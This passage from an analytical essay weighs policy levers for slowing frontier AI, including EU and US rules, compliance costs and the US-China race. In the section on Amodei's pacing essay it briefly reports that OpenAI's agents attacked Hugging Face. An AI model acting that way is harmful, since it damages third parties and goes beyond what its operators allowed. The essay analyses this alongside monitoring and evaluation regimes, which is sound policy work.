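
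According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant met the Commission in January 2025 to ask about transparency at the standards bodies and the mix of experts on JTC 21, the committee writing the rules. Companies have the most staff to spare for such committees and the most to gain from an easy standard.

Digital Policy Alert lists one of the main standards, on quality management, as adopted in July 2026 and in force from 14 October. It covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it carefully and still produce a bad system.

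By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for systems in areas such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the late standards as one official reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

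Companies may hurry to release products before these dates. A high-risk system on sale by then falls under the Act only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company with a nearly finished recruitment system therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's changes only buy time and are more cosmetic than real, because they leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Those demands may be bad for European companies, but they have little to do with the speed of frontier AI because they apply to particular uses of AI. A developer can train a more powerful model without selling it to a bank or a hospital.

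### General-purpose models in the EU

The postponement did not affect the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These rules include copyright duties and also require developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

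A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the code's two main documents as a framework that explains how the company handles risk in general and a report on how each model complies with that framework. The code also commits a company to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the company chooses the criteria.

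The Commission has a stronger power under the Act itself, which lets it require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office carry out inspections and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations, although National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) ties the office's new supervisory role to certain systems built on these models. An American developer ordered to withdraw a model would lose its European sales but could still train the next model at home.

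### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before release and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, though Winter and Bullock point out that this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

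New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban, which was the only provision that could have blocked a model's release.

Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy by chatbot, with fines of up to $10,000. A developer can comply by changing what its product does for people in Illinois, so the ban doesn't affect training.

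Even bills that mostly require documents meet resistance. A Utah bill with requirements much like California's died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside evaluator then repeats the check, and a board committee receives the results and makes sure any problems are fixed.

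Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor chosen by the government and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. An evaluator that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news, and nobody can force the company to act on the news. Still, the accord covers models during training, which SB 53 mostly doesn't.

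Several proposals in Congress would go further. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

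Democrats won both houses in November, and the bills may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to this.

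| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Who could stop a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission, within the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Write a safety framework and model reports | The developer, by its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework, report incidents | Nobody |
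| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside evaluator | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits and incident reports | The Secretary of Commerce |

None of these measures requires a developer to pass a government test before starting its next training run. In the worked example, only that requirement lengthens every cycle. Companies chose the main delays of 2026 themselves, after accidents or worrying test results. Published safety policies may have made those decisions easier, since OpenAI measured Astra against a threshold in its own rules.

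### What compliance costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (late 2025), Alexander estimated the cost of American safety laws. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, all of which mainly required companies to publish policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

He first estimated the cost of the tests. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, at $5 million and $15 million. A company would pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He expected OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would be at most about a thousandth of the total. When he asked people who worked at AI laboratories whether this seemed right, they said that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay,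 and suggested multiplying the figure by ten, which gave 1%. Outside audits and technology to track the location of chips, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next, might add another 1%.

The result depends heavily on the cost of training. If a company spends $1 billion on a model, tests costing $25 million are 2.5% of that cost, and the tenfold adjustment would make them 25%. The adjustment, which raises the original result from 0.1% to 1%, is based on informal conversations.

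The blog Strange Loop Canon objects that a company can't keep safety work separate from its other work, because evaluators need people's time and product teams have to wait for answers. Its example is Facebook, where the legal department has about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees (2.5%) but, in the blog's view, slows the business by far more than 2.5%. The blog also expects compliance to put off some of the young engineers the laboratories want to hire, and it expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

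The criticism of measuring the burden in money is sound, though the example doesn't show how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and some of what they prevent would have taken more time later. If the new rules add one week to a 26-week cycle and work on the next model has to wait, progress slows by 3.7%, whatever the evaluators cost. Alexander's 2% increase in training costs would delay each level by a few days. He considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten, but even a 10% increase would cause a one-time delay of only about three weeks if compute grows fivefold a year.

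Estimates of the burden of a single rule vary just as much. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock describe this as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The policy analyst Will Rinehart put the burden at up to 1,140 hours per business. Both could be roughly right if Winter and Bullock counted only sending the email and Rinehart included the work needed to prepare it. Even 1,140 hours is only about seven months of one employee's time, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

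The largest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Its chief economist estimated that replacing state AI laws with a federal one would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the total depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore of almost no use for judging what compliance costs a developer.

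Rules for AI models differ from rules for their users. Alexander contrasts the safety laws with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, under which a school, hospital or employer that used AI for important decisions would have to assess the system every year, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. He thinks such a law could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI. People who want to slow capabilities research should be wary of this kind of law, because it puts most of the burden on organisations that don't do that research. It would slow the research only indirectly, if developers lost enough sales to cut their research spending.

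### Paperwork, large firms and outdated thresholds

Publishing a safety framework doesn't make a model safer, because a company can write a vague one and follow it fully. Supporters of transparency laws reply that outsiders can compare the frameworks and that whistleblowers need something to measure a company against. Both replies are more convincing if someone independent also checks the company's internal systems, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

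A standard that sets a pass mark, rather than requiring a document, depends on having a good test. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to score higher on many safety benchmarks. If a regulator set a minimum score on TruthfulQA, for example, a developer could meet it by training a larger model, so the standard would encourage the progress it was supposed to slow.

Large companies can also bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports the argument of Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, that conflicting state rules could lead some smaller businesses to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA's members include some of the largest technology companies, which would also benefit from a single weak law. The frontier laws largely avoid the problem by exempting small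 developers. Some advantage to large firms may even be acceptable to people who want a slowdown, since a regulator can watch five companies more easily than fifty, though those five would have more influence over the regulator.

Exempting small developers requires a threshold, and thresholds soon go out of date. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind DeepSeek-R1. According to Scher and colleagues, R1's training run used less than half the compute of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in about two years a developer will be able to match today's 10^26-operation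 model with 10^25 operations.

Another problem with the EU's figure, according to Caputo, is that it counts the compute used for training, but a developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it. A regulator would have to stretch the law's wording quite far to count that extra reasoning. The Act also covers "models", but the danger may lie in an agent made of several models and tools. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky, but Caputo expects officials to rely on the threshold because they lack the staff to examine every candidate.

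Winter and Bullock think legislators should leave such definitions to an agency that can update them quickly. They admit that this gives unelected officials considerable power over an important technology, and they want Congress and the White House to supervise those officials. A legislature could also use a revenue threshold, as California partly does. That threshold wouldn't become outdated when training methods change, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

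### Building the capacity to regulate first

The most general objection is that regulators don't understand AI well enough to write good rules. Winter and Bullock mostly agree. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress tried to anticipate how people would copy music, but personal computers soon made the law obsolete. They also think bad rules tend to stay in place. But they reject waiting until the danger is obvious, because an agency needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and learn to use what companies tell it. An unprepared government would probably overreact in an emergency.

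Radical optionality is a proposal to regulate lightly now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Companies would publish information that isn't sensitive and report the rest confidentially. Once this reporting works, independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Governments would test models themselves and pay for others to do so. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect only after a specified trigger, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability.

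These measures aren't enough for someone who wants a slowdown now. Winter and Bullock chose them because they expect them to have a negligible effect on innovation, and they oppose both a treaty against frontier AI and a moratorium on data centres. They argue that supporters of stricter rules should back the proposal anyway, since those rules have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That prediction was easier to believe in April 2026, when they published the essay, than after the November elections. But a new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

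The proposal also takes time to carry out, and there may not be much. Winter and Bullock start from a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. A new agency could be well prepared if it takes the full ten years, but may still be hiring staff if it takes two.

Expertise doesn't guarantee moderate rules either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed many engineers who understood reactors, but a regulator gets blamed for an accident at a plant it approved, and much less for the pollution from a coal plant that runs because nobody built a reactor. An AI agency would probably have the same bias toward caution. People who want AI to slow down might welcome that, but Winter and Bullock would regard it as a failure.

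Even so, a standard that can stop a model requires much of what Winter and Bullock propose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. To make that finding in time, the department would need staff who could test the model themselves, or at least judge whether the developer's tests were sound.

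## Whether a slowdown hands the lead to less careful developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend an American model but not a Chinese one. Every measure described so far leaves some developers unrestricted. If those developers are less careful than the ones being slowed, a slowdown could make a catastrophe more likely.

Alexander raised this objection in 2022 about both companies and countries. Companies that worry about safety are the most likely to follow a voluntary rule, respond to criticism and hold back a risky model, so they fall behind companies that do none of this. American laws and protests mostly slow American developers, which helps Chinese ones.

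Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a weaker claim that is easy to confuse with these. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If he is right, restraint by a few companies achieves little, but it doesn't backfire. It would backfire only if it replaced a developer with an appreciably more dangerous one.

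Limits on research are the most likely to hand the lead to less careful companies, at least when they depend on researchers' consciences. Researchers with scruples about frontier AI would mostly have applied for jobs at the careful companies, so those companies lose the most when such people refuse to work on it. Withholding results is an exception, because it keeps ideas from competitors and preserves the discoverer's lead. A law with real penalties also carries less of this risk, because it binds careful and careless companies alike.

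Data rules are probably the most exposed to competition between countries. If an American court bars OpenAI from copying certain websites, a Chinese company can still copy them, and outsiders can't easily tell from the finished model that it did. Safety standards are easier to apply to foreign companies, because a country can require every model sold there to meet them. But that requirement wouldn't cover models a foreign company uses only at home, or open-weight models that people download.

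### Grace's three games

Grace thought people who talked about an arms race had not checked whether the incentives fit that description. She compared three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build something at a cost of one unit.

- In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units.
- In the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so both players lose ten units.
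- In the "safety-or-suicide race", building causes destruction half the time and an ordinary arms race the other half.

The table gives the average payoff to player A.

| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only B | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, player A does better by building, whatever player B does. In the suicide race, A does better by not building. In the safety-or-suicide race, A does best by doing whatever B does, so two players who can reassure each other that they won't build have no reason to build.

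The answer therefore depends on the chance of destruction, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p to A. If B builds, A gets −1 − 10p by building too and −10 by staying out. A should always build if p is below 45%, build only if B does when p is between 45% and 90%, and never build if p is above 90%. Grace put p at about 7%, which with her payoffs makes this an ordinary arms race.

But extinction is no worse than losing to a rival in these payoffs, and Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. If extinction means losing 100 units instead of ten, A should start building only if p is below about 8%. If a rival is already building, A should still join at any p below 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger.

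The result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose B alone would have a 7% chance of causing extinction, and a race between A and B would raise that chance. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, A should join only if the race adds less than 8.3 percentage points. If it counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the limit is 0.83 points. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than a Chinese victory can support racing only if they also think racing adds very little risk.

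### A case that looks like a reason to race

Grace's friends had a more careful argument for racing. They supposed that the other side will build powerful AI anyway and will probably get everyone killed. If there is any chance of survival, they argued, it matters enormously who is in control afterwards, because a foolish winner might use AI to lock in its current values forever. They added that safety research helps less than it seems, because the other side may not use it.

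Grace built a spreadsheet model to test this. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and spending on capabilities raises its chance of finishing first. Each player also benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work. She then chose numbers that seem to favour racing:

- An unaligned system has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
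- The rival is a slightly worse winner. It has a 5% chance of spoiling the excellent future that an aligned system makes possible, and 5% of its mediocre futures are actively bad.
- The rival spends nothing on safety.
- A player who also spends nothing on safety has a 50% chance of finishing first, and one who spends everything on safety has no chance.
- Half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival.

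In Grace's model, the player should still put as much as possible into safety. In a rough reconstruction, the best future is worth 1, doom 0 and a mediocre future 0.05 or −0.05, and half the full amount of safety work gives a 50% chance of an aligned system. If both sides race, the expected value is about 0.863, and it hardly matters who wins because neither system is aligned. If the player does only safety work, the rival wins but has a 50% chance of an aligned system, and the expected value is about 0.905.

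The result depends on how much of the safety work the rival uses. If only a tenth carries over, and the chance of winning falls linearly as safety effort rises, the best choice is to put slightly more than half of the effort into safety. This low carryover resembles Alexander's worry in 2022 that Facebook would ignore safety methods that OpenAI would apply. Grace says her models probably aren't very good and that plausible changes can reverse their conclusions. They still show that a dangerous rival isn't automatically a reason to speed up.

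### How much of a lead there is to spend

A leading developer can slow down for a while and still stay ahead. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Suppose an American developer's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of extra preparation reduces this by half a percentage point. The developer's lead over a Chinese rival is equally likely to be anything from four to 14 months, and whoever finishes first determines the risk. The table shows the total risk if the American developer's actions don't affect the rival's speed.

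| Delay | Chance of losing the lead | Total risk if the rival's system has a 20% risk | Total risk if the rival's system has a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 months | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 months | 20% | 9.6% | 8% |
| 8 months | 40% | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| 12 months | 80% | 16.8% | 10.4% |

Apart from the range of the lead, these numbers are invented, but the pattern should be fairly general. A delay shorter than the lead is safe, but a longer one can easily do more harm than good if the rival is much more dangerous. It does much less harm if the rival is nearly as careful. The benefit also depends on how much risk each month of delay removes. If each month removed a full percentage point, a six-month delay would bring the total risk down to 7.2% even with the more dangerous rival.

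The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that slowed down alone could be overtaken sooner than if they all slowed down together. An agreement among them could therefore allow a slowdown of several months without a treaty with China, but not one lasting years.

The lead may also be larger than comparisons of released models suggest, because companies may be holding back their best ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) cites a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders can't tell how much any withheld models add to the lead.

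A lead is not necessarily a decisive advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more often than they demonstrate it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In the table, this uncertainty mostly affects whether the figure in the rival's column should be 20% or 12%.

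### Alexander's later argument about China

In 2022 Alexander cited the race with China as a reason to doubt that slowing AI would help. In late 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argued that the race was a poor reason to oppose safety laws. He divided the race into compute, models and applications.

America had about ten times as much compute as China, which Alexander thought was worth one to two years, or half to one generation of models. (If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage is worth about 17 months.) Model quality depends mostly on compute, so America led there too. China was more likely to win on applications, because it is better at manufacturing and can more easily override objections about lost jobs or copyright.

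Alexander described China's strategy as "fast follow". In his account, China expected to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it would accept models one or two years behind America's and use smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap from growing to four or five years. It would also put its models into robots, drones and factories more quickly. He inferred that China's leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence, since otherwise they would be far more alarmed about being a year or two behind.

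He compared this lead with his estimate that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to training costs. If, without the laws, America could train a model ten times as big as China's best, it could train one about 9.8 times as big with them.

Alexander thought chip exports affected America's lead far more than the safety laws did. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the government allowed sales of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about two. With compute growing fivefold a year, a country with twice its rival's compute is about five months ahead, so exports could shorten America's lead by roughly a year, while the safety laws would shorten it by a few days. He complained that some of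 the loudest critics of safety laws, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, wanted to loosen export controls.

He also thought safety laws might help America. Rules on securing models would keep Chinese spies out, and technology for locating chips would make smuggling them harder. Visible American caution might also strengthen advocates of caution in China.

This argument supports cheap safety laws, but not halving the rate of progress. Alexander concedes that the threat from China would become a relevant objection if strong safety rules arrived around the time China solved its chip shortage, which he expected in the 2030s. The essay is therefore consistent with the one from 2022. He still thought that a large slowdown by America alone could lose a race, but the laws Congress and the states were considering in 2025 would have slowed progress far less than that.

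The US has since both loosened and tightened its export policy. Nvidia may now sell China its second-tier H200 chip under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while trying to develop its own chips, and was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If Bessent is right, America's compute lead is safer than Alexander feared, but Bessent is in charge of talks with China and so isn't a neutral judge of how the policy is going.

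### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, accepted most of Alexander's premises but rejected his conclusion. He doubted that anyone can measure the burden of compliance in money, and he thought Alexander relied too heavily on China's lack of interest in superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence. The Chinese government has often redirected enormous sums once it saw a strategic opportunity, and China now leads in electric cars, solar panels and several other industries that it entered late.

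Krishnan also listed five things that Alexander's conclusion depends on: how suddenly AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how many companies have the best models, how much regulation slows them, and how long China needs to catch up. With four possible values for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and he asked Claude to assign probabilities to them. The exercise shows how many assumptions the conclusion needs, though Claude's probabilities aren't evidence.

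Krishnan thinks the stakes of losing the race depend on what AI turns out to be. If it is an ordinary technology, a country that loses ends up like Europe, which isn't so bad. If AI can rapidly improve itself, losing may be permanent, and in a close race each month matters. Alexander's case for safety laws depends on superintelligence being important enough to justify them, but Krishnan points out that the more important it is, the more a small delay could matter. One reader replied that the first company to build self-improving AI might not win, because a competitor a few months behind could overtake it with a system that improves faster.

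Krishnan is right that China's intentions could change, but there was good evidence for Alexander's description of them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and aims to spread applications through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Several Chinese company leaders want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

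Transformer also describes how American companies used fear of China to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A sales pitch can be true, so this doesn't refute the race objection, but it is a good reason not to treat the objection's popularity in Washington as evidence for it. If American leaders keep announcing a race to superintelligence, they also risk convincing Chinese leaders to enter it.

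### Whether followers depend on the leader

People who worry about China often say that it will overtake America if America slows down. That is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. *America First*, a post on the blog MTS Live, concludes that slowing American models might slow everyone, even without a treaty.

The main way to copy a model is distillation, in which a company puts many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what a leading model trains on. But these would be worked answers from one of the best models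 available, and people paid 10 cents a word would charge about $1.3 billion to write as much. Anthropic has an interest in accusing its competitors of copying, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved.

China's lag is shorter than its compute would predict, which is weak evidence of copying. If compute were all that mattered, a tenfold disadvantage should put China about 17 months behind, but Epoch AI measured a gap of seven months. Alexander didn't think Chinese developers used their compute any more efficiently, and said that most advances in either country soon spread to the other, sometimes through theft. But published research, or an error in the estimate of China's compute, would produce the same pattern as distillation.

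There is also evidence on the other side. *America First*, written after Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3, says K3 was definitely borrowing something from American models. But it also says that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use, and that Chinese models are only months behind even though the laboratories have less compute. Krishnan thought in 2025 that theft wasn't driving Chinese innovation. He found that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's products lagged further behind than their underlying models did, because the products lacked the polish of Western ones. That would be surprising if the companies relied mainly on distillation, which copies the answers of finished products.

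A simple case shows how much the follower's dependence on the leader matters. Suppose the leader stops for 12 months and the follower is seven months behind. The follower can keep advancing at full speed until it catches up, because the leader's old models are still available to copy. An independent follower then continues at full speed and is five months ahead when the leader restarts. A follower that gets half its speed from copying is only two and a half months ahead, and the leader passes it five months later. A follower that can only copy never gets ahead.

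Chinese companies' dependence on American models doesn't preserve the American lead during a slowdown, but it limits what those companies can do after losing access to the models. This makes a moderate slowdown by American companies less risky than the race objection suggests. It doesn't make a long halt safe unless the dependence is almost complete.

*America First* suggests that companies could slow their public releases while continuing to work internally, which would deprive rivals of material to build on and preserve America's lead. That would address the worry about China but do very little for someone who fears an accident inside a laboratory. The post describes its argument as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones, which would help this debate a great deal.

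Amodei wants to stop unauthorised distillation altogether. If that succeeds, Chinese developers will fall further behind, so American developers will be able to slow down for longer without losing their lead. But Chinese developers will also have to develop more methods of their own, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

### What competition did to promises

Anthropic's pause commitment is a clear example of competition weakening a promise. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it should have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

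This condition makes the race objection part of company policy. It makes some sense, since a company that isn't ahead can't do much for the world by stopping. But a company is also most tempted to skip precautions when the race is close, and if every company adopts the same condition, none of them will pause then.

Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive tried to change the conditions instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that more powerful misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months.

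Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would let competitors check that a company is really slowing down. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he insisted that China must not overtake America and its allies, and he wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. A year or two is longer than the seven-month average lead, so he needs those controls, or an agreement with China, to get that much time.

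Competitors responded quickly, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised to admit evaluators. But endorsing a slower pace doesn't commit a laboratory to anything, and an agreement to adopt one may be illegal, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. By 21 September a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of making such an agreement at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had already warned that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. In November three lawyers advised companies on how to reduce the antitrust risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs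 Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

The government didn't offer that support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The White House accord that followed set no limit on the pace.

On 30 November Amodei asked again, this time mainly for laws. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that under one of his proposed principles, a government agency or licensed auditor would test models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after the September essay there were still no new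 laws or real enforcement.

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, repeating the complaint that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. On this view, rules help the large companies that ask for them, whereas the usual objection is that rules help those companies' careless competitors. Both objections could be true of the same law if it exempts some developers and burdens others. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially open-weight ones.

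Competition doesn't always make companies less cautious. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Other companies often then became more interested in the same practices, which he calls a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

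Anthropic's delayed training run is better evidence that a company can hold back in a close race. Anthropic had no assurance that OpenAI or Google would do the same. A six-week delay is weak evidence of whether any company would accept a year-long one, but it doesn't fit a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody holds back at all.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would directly answer the international form of the objection. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the governments to use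 the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions, which China opposed, came out. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

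None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The alert channel might stop an accident from becoming a military crisis. Shared testing methods would help if the governments ever wanted a common standard, but they could exchange methods for years without agreeing on what should happen to a model that fails.

Grace pointed out in 2022 that if America would gladly slow down alongside China, as is usually claimed, China would be in an excellent position to reduce the risk, since it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect America to accept. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the same gathering that America opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges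 U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Xi did not commit China to anything, and he did not propose a slowdown. Chinese state media had also reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. Alberto quotes a Global Times article that called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. That reading is unsurprising, since the plan combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. Still, in late 2026 the American president was refusing common rules before anyone had asked China to accept them, so nobody has yet tested whether China would refuse.

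## Whether the time gained is worth its cost

Even if the United States and China agreed, and a lever slowed every developer equally, the extra time would still have to be worth having. One objection that Grace collected is that slowing AI is futile because you will probably just die a few years later. Taken literally, this is weak, because even if AI were certain to kill everyone, a year's delay would give about eight billion people another year of life. A more worrying objection is that the year might do little to reduce the risk, while people went on dying of diseases that advanced AI could have cured.

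### What people could do with a year

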